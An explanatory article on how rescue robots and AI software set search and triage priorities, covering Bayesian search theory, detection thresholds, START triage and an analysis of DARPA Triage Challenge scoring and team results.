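# Search-and-rescue robots that use AI to set priorities: safety assurance, humanitarian limits and misleading data

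## What do rescue robots do, and which priorities can AI set?

Responders send rescue robots into disaster areas, by land, air or water, to do work that would be slow or dangerous for a person. Most of that work is observation. *Search and Rescue Robotics* (Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues), a handbook chapter covering the field up to 2006, lists search, mapping, structural inspection and remote medical assessment, along with heavier jobs such as moving rubble. AI software interprets the sensor data and recommends what to do next. Engineers call this decision support, because a person then accepts or rejects the recommendation. Prioritisation means recommending an order, such as which place to search first or whom to help first.

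Order matters because time is short and most of the people in need are out of sight. According to Murphy and colleagues, about 80% of survivors in urban disasters are on the surface of the rubble or in plain view. Only 20% come from the interior, although it often holds most of the victims. Mortality peaks after 48 hours, but rescuers can't simply hurry, because careless movement can bring down more of the building on the people inside.

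Much of the recent design work comes from the DARPA Triage Challenge, a three-year contest that the US military's research agency opened in 2023. Under DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), drones and ground robots must find and assess actors and manikins with simulated injuries, on courses that may include darkness, dust, smoke and loud noise.

### Platforms and sensors

Aerial drones cover large areas quickly and give responders an overhead view. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* that drones fly for a short time, carry little and struggle to hold still in wind. A shaking camera can hide the chest movement that shows whether someone is breathing. Drones rarely have room to fly inside a collapsed building, and *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (2026) notes that regulations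 also limit their use in cities.

Ground robots get closer and carry more, but they have to cross the debris. Wheeled robots suit heavy loads and open ground, while legged robots suit stairs, steep slopes and ledges. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes a team of robots that divided the work this way in an underground exploration contest. Tracked robots were the standard choice for rubble in 2006, although debris could wedge in the tracks and pull them off. Snake robots have long jointed bodies that can bend through gaps, but they are hard to control. One that Japanese researchers tested in an earthquake-damaged house in 2004 was 1.2 metres long and weighed 10 kilograms. Robot boats can inspect bridges and sea walls above and below the waterline. Small underwater vehicles mostly look for sunken cars and bodies, and they cope badly with strong currents.

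Each sensor on these machines registers something that a person usually shows or gives off, and software or a human observer infers from it that a person is there.

| Sensor | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Body shape, posture, visible blood and wounds | People in darkness or thick smoke, or under rubble |
| Thermal camera | Body heat, including at night | People against a background as warm as they are, or behind solid debris |
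| Lidar (laser ranging) | Distance and shape, for maps and for fixing a position | Whether a shape is alive; smoke also degrades the scan |
| Radar | Small chest movements from breathing and heartbeat | The heartbeat of someone who is moving; people deep in mixed rubble, at least reliably |
| Microphone | Speech, cries and answers to questions | Silent or unconscious people, or voices under loud noise |

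How well a sensor works depends heavily on the scene. Smoke and flames degrade colour cameras and lidar, and *Understanding Fire Through Thermal Radiation Fields for Mobile Robots* (2026) gives this as the reason to use thermal cameras in fires. But thermal cameras were no help in the ruins of the World Trade Center, because the voids were hot. *Introduction to the Use of Robotic Tools for Search and Rescue* (De Cubber, Doroftei and colleagues, 2017) notes that people in the sea are easier to detect at night, when their temperature differs more from the water's.

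Software can also hide a sensor's failure. In *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models*, Hughes, Hussing and colleagues (2025) tested a neural network that estimates heart rate from colour video. Its readings looked reasonable until the team found that it tended to report 72 to 78 beats a minute whatever the true rate was, an error that a medic who saw only the number would have had no reason to suspect.

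### Four decisions in one collapsed building

Suppose an earthquake at two in the morning brings down a five-storey apartment block and damages the houses around it. Software could influence four decisions over the next few days, and different people would act on its output for each one.

**Where to search.** The incident commander first uses ordinary knowledge about where people are likely to be. When most people are at home, for example, an apartment block probably holds more of them than the shops across the road. Software can then turn drone images into a three-dimensional map of the site, which De Cubber and colleagues see as a way to help decide which buildings to enter first. More ambitious software would also rank the parts of the site by combining the chance that someone is there with the chance that a search would find them. The commander would use that ranking to assign teams to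 sectors.

AI can help set the order in which a search team checks possible sightings of survivors. For example, as a small tracked robot searches a building, its software might mark a dozen possible people from signs such as warm patches, a shape like an arm or a sound that may be a voice. The software sorts these sightings by confidence, and the robot's operator and the search team's leader use the list to decide whether to move the robot closer, try another sensor or send people. Human search teams already verify possible sightings. In the procedure Murphy and colleagues describe, a team that finds any sign of a survivor calls over another team to verify it, and extrication begins only if the second team agrees.

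**Which casualty to reach or treat first**

The teams confirm three casualties, a term that covers the dead as well as the injured. One climbs out and walks. Another answers questions, but a slab pins his legs. The third breathes very fast and does not respond. Software might label her the most urgent, and a medic would act on that label. The leader of the digging crew must also consider time, because extrication usually takes four to ten hours and the most urgent casualty may be the slowest to reach. The order of rescue can therefore differ from the order of urgency, and the humanitarian rule that need should set the order does not specify how to count those hours.

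**When to stop searching.** Rescue teams mark each void with the time of the search and what they found. Software can add up the marks and show what remains, but the commander decides when to move the teams elsewhere or declare the rescue phase over. This decision rests on evidence of absence, which is harder to check than a sighting. Someone can go and look at a warm patch that a robot reports, but when the robot reports nothing, the team can only check whether its sensors could have detected a person in that void. Competitions give little practice in this decision. A run in the DARPA contest can end once the robots have reported on every casualty, and the organisers know how many there are, unlike the commander at the apartment block.

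### Autonomous movement and autonomous judgement

"Autonomous" can mean that a robot steers itself or that its software interprets the scene without human help. A robot can have one ability without the other.

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot directly from a distance. *Tele-Traversability* (2026) still treats this as critical on unknown, complex terrain where full autonomy is impractical or unwelcome. Even a teleoperated robot can carry software that ranks casualties, and Hughes and colleagues built a system close to this. A drone locates people from above, ground robots go to each of them, and a user triggers the heart and breathing measurements once a robot is in the right position. The software then estimates vital signs and classifies injuries by itself. The team lists ground robots that drive themselves to victims as future work.

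DARPA draws the same line in its rules for the final event in November 2026. Software must locate people, identify casualties, assess their health and assign a triage category with no human help at all. Team members may not mark a region of interest, take a photograph, or confirm or reject a category that the software proposes. Movement is another matter. On three of the four component tests a team may teleoperate its robot, or have a person carry the sensors round the course by hand. So a human being with a box of cameras can count as the vehicle for a fully autonomous judgement. (The ban on human correction lets the judges score the software alone. It is a condition of the contest, and no argument for removing the human check at a real disaster.)

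By contrast, a drone that follows a preset route and sends back video moves by itself but sets no priorities. The person watching the video makes every decision. Small fixed-wing drones used after the 2005 hurricanes in the United States could already fly preset routes, but responders preferred to direct them.

Some systems both locate and assess casualties. The four-legged robots in the work of Rusiecki and colleagues are meant to locate casualties autonomously. A Bayesian network, which models how likely various signs are to occur together, combines the results of separate detectors for bleeding, breathing and alertness, and infers signs that no detector observed. This makes the assessment more complete, but a medic would want to know whether an entry such as "respiratory distress: present" comes from a measurement of breathing or was inferred from other injuries.

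### Triage and the START steps

Triage is sorting casualties by urgency when there are too few responders to treat everyone at once. Wisnesky, Kirkland and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* that, unlike in ordinary emergency care, responders do not automatically give priority to the most severe cases but try to do the best they can for the largest number. The usual categories are immediate (red), delayed (yellow), minor (green), and dead or expected to die (black).

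START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment, is a common way to assign them. It dates from the 1980s and takes less than a minute per casualty. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* gives the order of the checks (walking, breathing, circulation, mental status), and *Expert consensus on the evaluation and diagnosis of combat injuries* gives the thresholds that responders memorise as "30-2-can-do". In practice:

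1. The responder tells everyone who can walk to go to a meeting point. Those who manage it are minor.
2. If a casualty is not breathing, the responder opens the airway. Someone who then starts to breathe is immediate; someone who does not is dead or expected to die.
3. A casualty who takes more than 30 breaths a minute is immediate.
4. The responder presses a fingernail and watches the colour return. If that takes more than two seconds, circulation is poor and the casualty is immediate.
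5. A casualty who cannot follow a simple command is immediate. Everyone still left is delayed.

The checks are crude, but each has a reason. For example, walking to a meeting point on command suggests a working brain and circulation and no major structural damage to the body, according to *Developing a translational triage research tool*, a paper on a related method.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity*, applied START retrospectively to the records of 105 patients who reached one hospital after the 2018 Hualien earthquake in Taiwan, using blood pressure in place of the fingernail test. They classed 79 patients as minor, 21 as delayed, one as immediate and four as dead or expected to die (the black category). All four in the black category died. Nine of the 79 "minor" patients needed observation or a hospital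 bed, so the label does not mean unhurt. Lin and colleagues also advise hospitals that use START to treat the black category first, because a hospital has the means to attempt resuscitation. In the field the same colour puts a person last, so a category can set the order of treatment only once someone has specified what resources are available.

START's accuracy is in doubt even when people apply it. Wisnesky and colleagues reviewed 32 studies, most of them simulations, and found the results too varied to combine. They also cite an earlier review that judged START too inaccurate to be a reliable disaster tool. One of the few studies of a real event covered 208 victims of the 2005 London bombings. Each triage system it compared put only half of the critically injured in its top category, although none put anyone there wrongly. Software that applied START perfectly would make the same errors.

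Most rescue robots could not carry out START as written. DARPA forbids contact with casualties, which rules out opening an airway or pressing a fingernail. The robots instead work at a distance, using a camera to look for blood, radar to measure breathing, and a loudspeaker and microphone to give an instruction and record the reply. A robot may therefore base a red label on different evidence than a paramedic would.

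### Misses and false alarms

A miss, or false negative, occurs when the system does not report a person who is present. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when it reports a person who is not there. Designers can usually reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other, which they do by changing how much evidence the software needs before it reports a sighting.

If only one of the dozen sightings in the apartment block is a person, and each takes ten minutes to check, one team needs two hours to check them all. A stricter setting might cut the list to three and the work to half an hour, but if the real person is among the nine sightings removed, nobody will know, and the team will mark the void as searched and move on. A search can therefore often accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, because the team can identify a false alarm by looking again, but after a miss it usually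 has no reason to look again.

False alarms can still harm people, because the two hours spent on them might have gone to another void with a living person in it. A crew that starts digging on a false report loses far more time and risks a further collapse. Operators who have checked eleven sightings and found only warm pipes may also pay less attention to the twelfth. Sending a robot to look again should require little evidence, but committing a crew to hours of excavation should require much more. Contest scores can't determine how much evidence each decision needs. DARPA's search test deducts points for false alarms and makes a team eligible for a prize once it finds 60% of the casualties. That is a sensible minimum for a competition, but a team could meet it and still miss four people in ten.

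Triage can also go wrong in two ways. Under-triage means failing to recognise someone who could benefit from urgent care, and over-triage means spending scarce resources on someone too early or without need. In an ordinary emergency department, over-triage mostly wastes resources, but when one medic has twenty casualties to treat, each unnecessary red label makes another casualty wait.

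## How does the software decide where to search and whom to reach first?

The arithmetic for choosing where to search is much older than rescue robots. The mathematician Bernard Koopman developed it during the Second World War for the US Navy, which was hunting German submarines. The US Coast Guard applied it to civilian rescue in the 1950s. According to *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, a 2003 review for the Coast Guard, maritime rescue agencies around the world soon adopted it and have used it since. Drone software published in 2026 starts from the same quantities.

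### Bayesian search

Planners divide the map into areas and estimate two numbers for each. The probability of area is the chance that the missing person is there. The probability of detection is the chance that a search of the area finds the person if the person is there. Multiplying them gives the chance that a search succeeds:

*chance of success = probability of area × probability of detection*

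Suppose a walker is missing, and the planners give area A a probability of 0.6 and area B 0.4. In either area, a search has a 0.5 chance of finding her if she is there. Searching A therefore has a 0.30 chance of success and searching B 0.20, so the team goes to A, and it finds nothing. She could still be in A, because the team misses half the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the new values:

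1. The chance that she was in A and the team missed her is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.
2. The chance that she is in B, which nobody has searched, is still 0.40.
3. No other possibilities remain, and these two add up to 0.70. Dividing each by 0.70 gives 0.43 for A and 0.57 for B.

Searching B now has a 0.29 chance of success, against 0.21 for searching A again, so B comes next.

If the search of B is empty too, the same calculation returns A to 0.6 and B to 0.4, their starting values. A commander who saw only those percentages could not tell that two searches had failed, although by then the plan had an even chance of having found the walker. The Coast Guard review therefore argues that search managers should also see the cumulative chance of success. In its own example, three areas hold 30%, 60% and 10% of the probability, and teams search the two likelier ones with a 90% chance of detection. That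 plan should succeed 81% of the time. If it fails, Bayes' rule gives 47% for the two searched areas combined and 53% for the unsearched one. Those nearly equal figures don't show how unlikely the failure was, which is a reason to ask whether the walker is in any of the three areas. The formula cannot account for the possibility that she has left, for example by taking a bus home, because it only moves probability between areas that someone has already listed.

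Searchers can estimate the probability of detection from experiments. Koopman (1956), in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, examined the uncertainty that remains in the act of detection itself. The usual measure is the effective sweep width, which is the width of a strip around the searcher's path such that the searcher misses as many objects inside it as he finds outside it. Multiplying that width by the distance travelled, and dividing by the size of the area, gives the coverage. For searchers on irregular paths, Koopman's formula is then:

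*probability of detection = 1 − e^(−coverage)*

For example, a team with a sweep width of 30 metres that walks a total of 20 kilometres in an area of 0.6 square kilometres reaches a coverage of 1 and has a 63% chance of detection. Walking another 20 kilometres raises that chance to only 86%, so the extra effort may do more good elsewhere.

Planners on land set the probability of area from experience, terrain, weather and what is known about similar people, because no experiment can determine it. Lost hikers, for instance, tend to keep going forward rather than retrace their steps. When the evidence supports several scenarios, planners draw a map for each and average the maps, using weights that are subjective, according to the review. The software then uses these numbers, which a few people agreed on in a meeting, to calculate results to two decimal places.

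Planners make a value judgement when they choose what to maximise. Suppose B were dense forest, where a search has only a 0.2 chance of detecting someone who is there. After the empty search of A, searching B would have a 0.11 chance of success and searching A again would have a 0.21 chance, so the team would return to A. That makes sense if the aim is to find someone soon, but a person in the forest would wait longer because forest is hard to search. The formula also leaves out survival. If B is a freezing ridge and A a mild valley, a planner who wants to find the walker alive has to consider how fast her chances of survival fall in each place while the team searches the other.

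### From an aerial image to a sighting

A search drone spots people using a camera and a detector, usually a neural network. Developers train the detector on images in which annotators have drawn a box around every person. These images have to resemble what the drone will see during a search, because a person seen from 80 metres up may fill only a few dozen pixels, and someone lying under a bush looks little like someone standing on a path. For each new image, the detector outputs boxes around possible people, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software reports only the boxes that score above a threshold.

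If the scores are accurate probabilities, so that eight in ten of the boxes scored 0.8 really do contain a person, then the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is:

*threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)*

A rescue service that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a wasted check should look at anything with at least a 1% chance of being a person. If it considers a miss nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 10%. This ratio weighs a human life against other people's time, so it cannot be learned from images, however many there are. Engineers can set it without noticing, because leaving the threshold at a default of 50% treats a miss and a wasted check as equally bad.

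The threshold also changes the search map. Suppose an operator makes the detector stricter to reduce false alarms, and its chance of detecting the walker falls from 0.5 to 0.3. An empty search of A is then weaker evidence that she isn't there. The chance that she was there and the drone missed her is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which leaves A at 0.51 and B at 0.49, so the drone should search A again before B. If the route software still uses 0.5, it will send the drone to B.

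The route software needs a realistic figure for what the detector can find. In *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment*, Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues (2025) flew an autonomous drone in search of people over Mediterranean karst, a rough limestone landscape. They steered it using a probability map and a model of the detector's performance. The results strongly indicated that the model matched the detector's actual performance in the field. This supports the method in that terrain, but another landscape would need its own measurements.

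### Routes for several robots

After ranking the areas, the software still has to plan the flights. A drone with thirty minutes of battery may do better to search three middle-ranked areas close together than the top-ranked area at the far end of a valley. Several drones that share one map may also all fly to the same place unless the software sends them to different ones.

Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame (2026), in *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue*, tackle both problems in a simulation built from three real missing-person cases in Yosemite National Park. The software works as follows:

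1. It divides the land into 30-metre squares and scores each one with five models of how lost people behave. The models use the distance from the last known position, the direction of the intended destination, the nearest road or stream, the elevation and the watershed.
2. Each drone keeps an estimate for every square, along with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. It draws a random value from the plausible range for each nearby square and heads for the highest. This is Thompson sampling. Likely squares usually win the draw, but an uncertain square sometimes wins, and so the drones don't ignore it for ever.
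3. A penalty for coming within 300 metres of another drone spreads the team out.
4. The drones share what they saw and update their estimates. An empty look at a wooded square changes the estimate less than an empty look at open ground, because trees may have hidden the person.

In the simulation, a drone over the right square had only about a 40% chance of detecting the person. In one run a drone flew over him and missed him, and he was found on another pass three planning steps later. In the larger search area, 3.8 square kilometres, five drones found the person in 75% of runs and took 466 seconds on average. Twenty drones found him in 91% of runs and took 161 seconds on average. A systematic sweep was slower in every configuration. Knowledge of the terrain did little to speed up the search, but it raised the success rate in the larger area. Real teams would probably do worse, because the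 simulated drones never lost contact with each other.

Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame chose some of the system's weights for convenience. They weight the five behaviour models equally, as a reasonable default. They set the weight on distance high enough that no cost in the route calculation is negative, because the path-finding algorithm gives correct answers only under that condition. That is a good engineering reason, but the same weight also determines how far a drone will detour to look at a promising square, and their reason for setting it doesn't take into account how long a person can wait.

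How much the choice of aim matters is clearest in Dantas, Shiguemori and Chaves (2026), in *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers*. Their software can pursue either of two aims. It can collect as much probability as possible within a time limit, or it can fly as little as possible while still collecting a required minimum. In both cases it generates many candidate routes, penalises those that would drain a battery, and keeps improving the best ones for up to two minutes. (An exact solver would be preferable, but with a hundred places to visit it sometimes had no usable plan in that time.)

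In one small simulated mission, a single drone found 80% of the victims when its aim was to collect as much probability of finding them as possible, but only 5% when its aim was to save travel while meeting a low minimum requirement. With the travel-saving aim, it made more observations (126 against 36) but kept circling ground that was easy to reach, because that met the requirement with the least work. Raising the minimum increased the share of victims found to 65%. These results come from one artificial map, so the exact percentages mean little, but such a large gap from a single setting deserves attention. In a separate comparison, replacing the optimiser with a simple rule of flying to the best nearby target lowered the result by only about seven percentage points.

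Dantas and colleagues also gave the software faulty maps. It found 52% of victims with an exact map and 38% with no prior information. Scattered errors did limited harm, and the software still found 41% with the noisiest map. It found only 20% when the map was strongly wrong in a consistent direction, so a commander who seriously doubts the prior information would do better to start with a blank map.

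More surprisingly, revising the routes during the flight brought no measurable benefit, which the team attributes to the computing time each revision takes. The way their map treats empty visits may also limit the benefit. A visit that finds no one cuts a square's probability to nearly zero, whereas area A in the walker example kept 0.43. The software therefore calculates little benefit from sending a drone back to a square, even if the drone overlooked someone there.

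At sea the person also moves, so maritime planners shift the centre of the map with the wind and current, and widen it as the uncertainty about the drift grows. *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (2026), on people who fall overboard, factors the probability that the person is at each point into the score used to plan the drone's route. This score also steers the drone away from points it has already visited.

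A search-and-rescue robot sometimes has to choose between pursuing victims it has located and covering unexplored ground, where there may be no one to find. The doctoral thesis *Integrated Model Predictive and Human-Inspired Control for Search-and-Rescue Robotics* (Baglioni, 2026) describes a controller that makes this choice during the mission. It uses model predictive control, which means that it simulates the next stretch of time, acts on the best plan and then simulates again. The robot can't search for others while it attends to a known victim, so any rule for making the choice has to assign a value to finding people nobody has seen yet.

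For firefighting, Baglioni proposes leaving more of the choice to a person. The software works out temporary destinations for the robot and explains them, and a firefighter selects one on a screen. He gives moral responsibility as one reason for involving the firefighter. Most of the tests in the thesis are simulations, but it also includes some laboratory experiments.

### From vital signs to urgency

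When a robot reaches a casualty, separate programs turn the sensor signals into findings. One counts the rise and fall of the chest to get a breathing rate. Another measures the pulse from much smaller movements or from faint changes in skin colour. An image classifier labels the head, torso and limbs as normal or wounded, and marks amputations. Others check the eyes, speech and movement for signs of alertness.

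If the software watches a chest for only ten seconds, one miscounted breath changes the estimated rate by six breaths a minute, which could easily move someone across the START threshold of 30. Watching for a full minute reduces that error to one breath a minute, but the extra fifty seconds per person add up to almost seventeen minutes for twenty casualties, so how long the robot should stay depends partly on the people it has not reached yet.

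The software then has to combine the findings, which Rusiecki and colleagues do with their Bayesian network. They found no public disaster data from which to learn its probabilities, so they interviewed three medical experts, turned the experts' statements into numbers and asked the experts for corrections. They gave strong links between two signs, such as a leg amputation and severe bleeding, a probability between 0.8 and 0.95, and moderate links 0.4 to 0.6. In the network, a casualty with a head wound has a 0.7 probability of having closed eyes.

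If the camera detects an amputated leg but the blood detector fails, the network averages over the detector's possible results, weighted by their likelihood, and infers that severe bleeding is probably present. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) presents this as a major advantage because the assessment can continue when one component fails. In a field trial, the network raised the share of correct findings from 14% to 53%. The link between amputation and bleeding can also spread an error: if the camera mistakes a folded leg for an amputation, the network wrongly infers severe bleeding as well. Rusiecki and colleagues did not observe such a cascade, but they identify it as a risk that needs testing.

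Their version also enters each detector's result as a plain category, so a low-confidence wound detection counts as much as a nearly certain one. The team suggests adding confidence scores later.

A robot usually sees a casualty more than once, and Bayes' rule can combine the observations. Suppose one casualty in five is bleeding severely, and a detector reports blood for 80% of those casualties and 10% of the others. One positive report raises the chance of severe bleeding from 20% to 67%, and a second raises it to 94% if the detector's errors in the two reports are independent. But the detector may mistake the same red jacket for blood in two frames taken from the same angle, in which case the second frame adds almost no information and a view from the other side would be much more useful.

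A casualty's condition can also change. Someone who answered clearly twenty minutes ago and is silent now may be getting worse, and software that averaged the two observations would hide the change. The older answer should count for less as time passes, but the change itself may be the most urgent finding. The software must also match each observation to the right person, because a wrong match could attribute one person's wounds to another. In the system of Rusiecki and colleagues, matching algorithms group the observations from drones and ground robots by casualty before the network combines them.

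Even a perfect medical assessment does not determine whom to reach first. Suppose one casualty has a 90% chance of belonging in the immediate category and is eight minutes away, while another has a 60% chance and is two minutes away. If the software ranks by severity alone, it sends the medic to the distant casualty. If it divides the chance by the travel time, the nearer casualty ranks first by a wide margin. The DARPA contest doubles the points for spotting severe bleeding or respiratory distress early enough for treatment to help, which gives teams a reason to build fast systems. Showing that software follows any such rule does not show that the rule is fair.

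### Planners that use language models

Language models have entered rescue robotics in two roles, with different risks. In one, a vision-language model takes an image and a written question and returns text, so it can describe a casualty without a specially built detector for each injury. *Autonomous Search-and-Triage Robots for the DARPA Triage Challenge* describes how the University of Pennsylvania uses such models, alongside other neural networks, to perceive victims and assess their condition. The team, Hughes and colleagues, has run its system on real robots in two rounds of the contest, most recently in Georgia in October 2025. The wording of the question can determine who makes the value judgement. If the question is "Is this person badly hurt?", the model has to decide what counts as badly hurt. Asking "Is there blood on the ground beside this person?" leaves that decision to a medic.

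In the other role, a language model helps with the planning. *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026) proposes a system in which a large language model interprets the commander's orders, given in ordinary language, to determine what the robots should do. Policies trained by hierarchical reinforcement learning then carry this out. In this kind of training, software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Higher-level policies choose goals, and lower-level policies choose the moves that reach them. Because the designers set the reward, they make some of the trade-offs between speed, coverage and severity before the commander gives any orders.

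If a commander says "Search the school first, but don't forget the people on the roofs", the order is clear to a human crew, who will judge when to leave the school. A route planner needs a number, such as the share of drones to hold back or the minutes to spend before moving on. If the order contains no number, the language model or the trained policy has to supply one, and the commander can correct it only if the software displays it before the robots leave. A high success rate in simulation would not show that the number was right, because robots can efficiently complete a mission the commander did not intend. Testing this step would require experienced commanders to give realistic orders and then compare the resulting goals with what they had intended.

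## How well do robots triage casualties in controlled trials?

Organisers of a staged disaster can count a triage system's mistakes because they placed the casualties and chose the injuries. After a real earthquake, nobody knows how badly each person was hurt until much later, if ever. The main public evidence from staged disasters comes from the DARPA Triage Challenge, which ran from November 2023 to November 2026. Teams competed once a year, twice at a training centre in Perry, Georgia, and then in the final at Disaster City, a training site in Texas.

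### The staged disasters

The casualties were actors and manikins with simulated injuries. Under DARPA's rules for the final, they could lie in the open, under a shallow layer of rubble, or in a group with overlapping limbs, while the walking wounded moved around them. Teams knew the general setting in advance but not the layout, and they had no internet connection. A course could include smoke, fog, dust, flashing lights, hot spots, simulated explosions and complete darkness, and the rules banned using lamps to light the scene. The rules excluded uncontrolled fire, extreme temperatures and hazardous materials, so a good score doesn't show how well a robot would perform in a burning building or near a chemical leak. Courses lasted between 5 and 30 minutes.

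People could drive the robots, but the rules required fully autonomous triage algorithms on every course. Team members could not type in reports or confirm or reject a category that the system proposed, and any questions a robot asked a casualty had to come from software. During the component tests, the crew could see where the software had reported casualties but not its assessments of them.

In 2025, a single score combined finding casualties and assessing them, so a low score could mean that a team had missed people or misjudged their condition. For the final, DARPA split the job into four component tests, or gates. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes these gates and the later runs that included medics.

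| Gate | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Location | Find casualties within 15 minutes | Earlier finds earn more; false alarms lose points |
| 2. Rapid triage | Assign each casualty a category within 5 minutes, with the positions given in advance | Earlier correct answers earn more; wrong ones lose points |
| 3. Trauma assessment | Report injuries, alertness and evacuation priority | Correct answers as a share of all correct, wrong and missing ones |
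| 4. Vital signs | Measure heart and breathing rates from a distance | Same as gate 3 |

In gates 3 and 4, a wrong answer lowers the score as much as no answer. For example, a system that reports eight injuries, gets six right and misses four others scores 6 ÷ (6 + 2 + 4), or 50%, for injury detection.

### When reporting a casualty pays

The location score adds up, over the whole run, how many casualties the system has found so far:

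*score = 100 × sum over time of (casualties found − 0.5 × false alarms) ÷ (casualties × time steps)*

A time step is five seconds, so a 15-minute run has 180 of them. If the result is negative, the score is zero.

If a course has ten casualties and the robots find all of them at minute 5, the first 60 steps add nothing and each of the other 120 adds ten. The total is 1,200 out of a possible 1,800, a score of 67. If the software also reports four false alarms at the same moment, each of those 120 steps adds only eight, and the score falls to 53. The same false alarms at minute 14 would lower the score by only about a point because few steps remain, and a casualty found that late would add little for the same reason.

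The formula also implies how sure the software should be before it reports someone. Let *p* be the chance that a sighting is a real casualty. In every remaining time step, a report gains 1 with probability *p* and loses 0.5 with probability 1 − *p*, so it pays on average when:

*p − 0.5 × (1 − p) > 0, which means p > 1/3*

The number of remaining steps multiplies both the gain and the loss, so the threshold stays at one third from minute 1 to minute 14. This is the threshold formula for detectors again, with a miss counted as twice as bad as a false alarm. The contest therefore rewards a team for not reporting a sighting that has a 20% chance of being real, though most search teams would presumably want a robot to take another look at it. DARPA had to discourage guessing, and a penalty of this size does that, but a team that sells its contest system to a fire service should lower the threshold.

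The software can often wait before reporting a sighting, but the one-third rule assumes that it must report now or never. For example, if a sighting at minute 5 has a 50% chance of being real, reporting it at once is worth 0.25 of a casualty for each of the ten remaining minutes, or 2.5 in total. If the robot could determine whether the sighting was real by looking for one more minute, it would report only real casualties, for an expected value of 0.5 for each of nine minutes, or 4.5. The second look is better unless the robot has something more valuable to do with that minute. DARPA also caps the number of casualties a team can report in a run and doesn't reveal the cap beforehand, which gives teams another reason to hold back doubtful sightings.

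### Calling a living person dead

Gate 2 has five categories. The two urgent ones are severe bleeding, which needs treatment within five minutes, and airway or breathing trouble, which needs it within ten. Casualties who should survive at least 25 minutes without help are non-urgent, and the software must separate those who can walk from those who can't. The fifth category is dead. Both the categories and the thresholds differ from START's. For example, breathing rate alone counts as respiratory distress only above 35 breaths per minute, compared with 30 in START.

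The scoring formula has the same form as in gate 1, but counts correctly triaged casualties instead of found ones and wrong categories instead of false alarms. Each wrong category lowers the score by 0.5 per time step, whatever the mistake, so calling a living person dead is penalized as much as saying that someone with a minor injury can walk when he can't.

This matters most when the software is unsure. Suppose it gives a motionless casualty a 40% chance of being dead, a 35% chance of having an airway injury and a 25% chance of bleeding severely. Reporting "dead" has the highest expected gain, at 0.1 per time step against 0.025 for the airway injury. Yet the software also estimates a 60% chance that she is alive and needs help within minutes. A medic who saw only the label would probably go to someone else. The gate doesn't allow a team to revise a report, so the software can't correct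 the label if she moves.

Equal penalties imply that every mistake is equally bad, a weighting hardly any medic would choose. One could still defend them as the simplest choice, since any other weighting would require DARPA to specify how much worse one mistake is than another.

The evacuation categories in gate 3 make it easy to make the same mistake. Unresponsive casualties have the highest priority if they are alive and the lowest if they are dead. The dead are in the same class as people who can walk, because neither group needs an early seat. The software has to tell the living from the dead by detecting vital signs without touching them, so one missed sign of breathing can move a person from the top class to the bottom. In the score, this error counts the same as any other wrong answer.

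### The 2024 and 2025 scores

DART, a team from the research organisation Battelle, won the first event. DARPA (2024) announced that DART could not collect prize money because it already had DARPA funding, so the prizes went to two self-funded teams, Coordinated Robotics and UAS-DTU. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* lists the scores for each run, which are more informative than the ranking. Six of the eleven teams scored zero on at least two of their three runs. DART's final score of 92.5 is the average of its two best runs (79 and 106) and leaves out its third, which scored 61. The same calculation gives every other team's score except PRONTO's, which is listed slightly higher. This is a fair way to measure what a technology can do at its best, but a rescue service also needs to know about its worst runs.

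The 2025 event used a different points system, so its higher scores can't be used to measure progress. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, a team earned 5 points for locating a casualty accurately, 4 for correctly reporting whether the casualty had severe bleeding, and 4 for doing the same for respiratory distress. It lost 2 points for a wrong answer on either condition. Correct heart and breathing rates earned only 1 point each. A team that guessed by coin toss whether each casualty had severe bleeding would have gained an average of 1 point per casualty, so part of any total could come from guessing.

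Teams ran two scenarios, the crash of a C-130 transport plane and a night ambush. Ordered by their night scores, they did as follows:

| Team | Overall place | Night ambush | Plane crash | Night score as a share of crash score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Robotics | 3rd | 279 | 267 | 104% |
| UAS-DTU | 5th | 278 | 109 | 255% |
| RoboScout | 2nd | 247 | 383 | 64% |
| DART | 1st | 192 | 536 | 36% |
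| Chiron | 6th | 181 | 176 | 103% |
| PRONTO | 4th | 162 | 321 | 50% |
| AIR TAGS | 7th | 110 | 33 | 333% |
| Robotika | 8th | 0 | 36 | 0% |
| TTT | 9th | 0 | 0 | none |

DART won with 728 total points to RoboScout's 630, but its night score was only 36% of its plane crash score, and three teams beat it at night. Darkness can't fully explain the drop, since four teams scored higher at night than at the crash, including UAS-DTU, whose score more than doubled. Something about each system, perhaps its sensors or the examples its developers trained it on, suited one scene better than the other.

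On this evidence, a fire chief who bought the overall winner for night work would have chosen the fourth-best system for the job. But there was only one run per scenario, and a robot falling over in the first minute could produce the same gap in scores. The published tables also omit the number of casualties on each course, so a score of 192 points cannot be converted into a share of people found or correctly assessed.

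### Robots working with medics

The 2025 event also included an exercise outside the scored competition. According to *DARPA Triage Challenge Event 2 Highlights* (2025), a video summary from DVIDS, the US military's media service, it was the first time that medics and the contest's robot teams had worked together to identify casualties in real time. Battelle, describing its own product, reports that its system was one of four selected for such a demonstration and that medics praised it highly, but gives no measurements.

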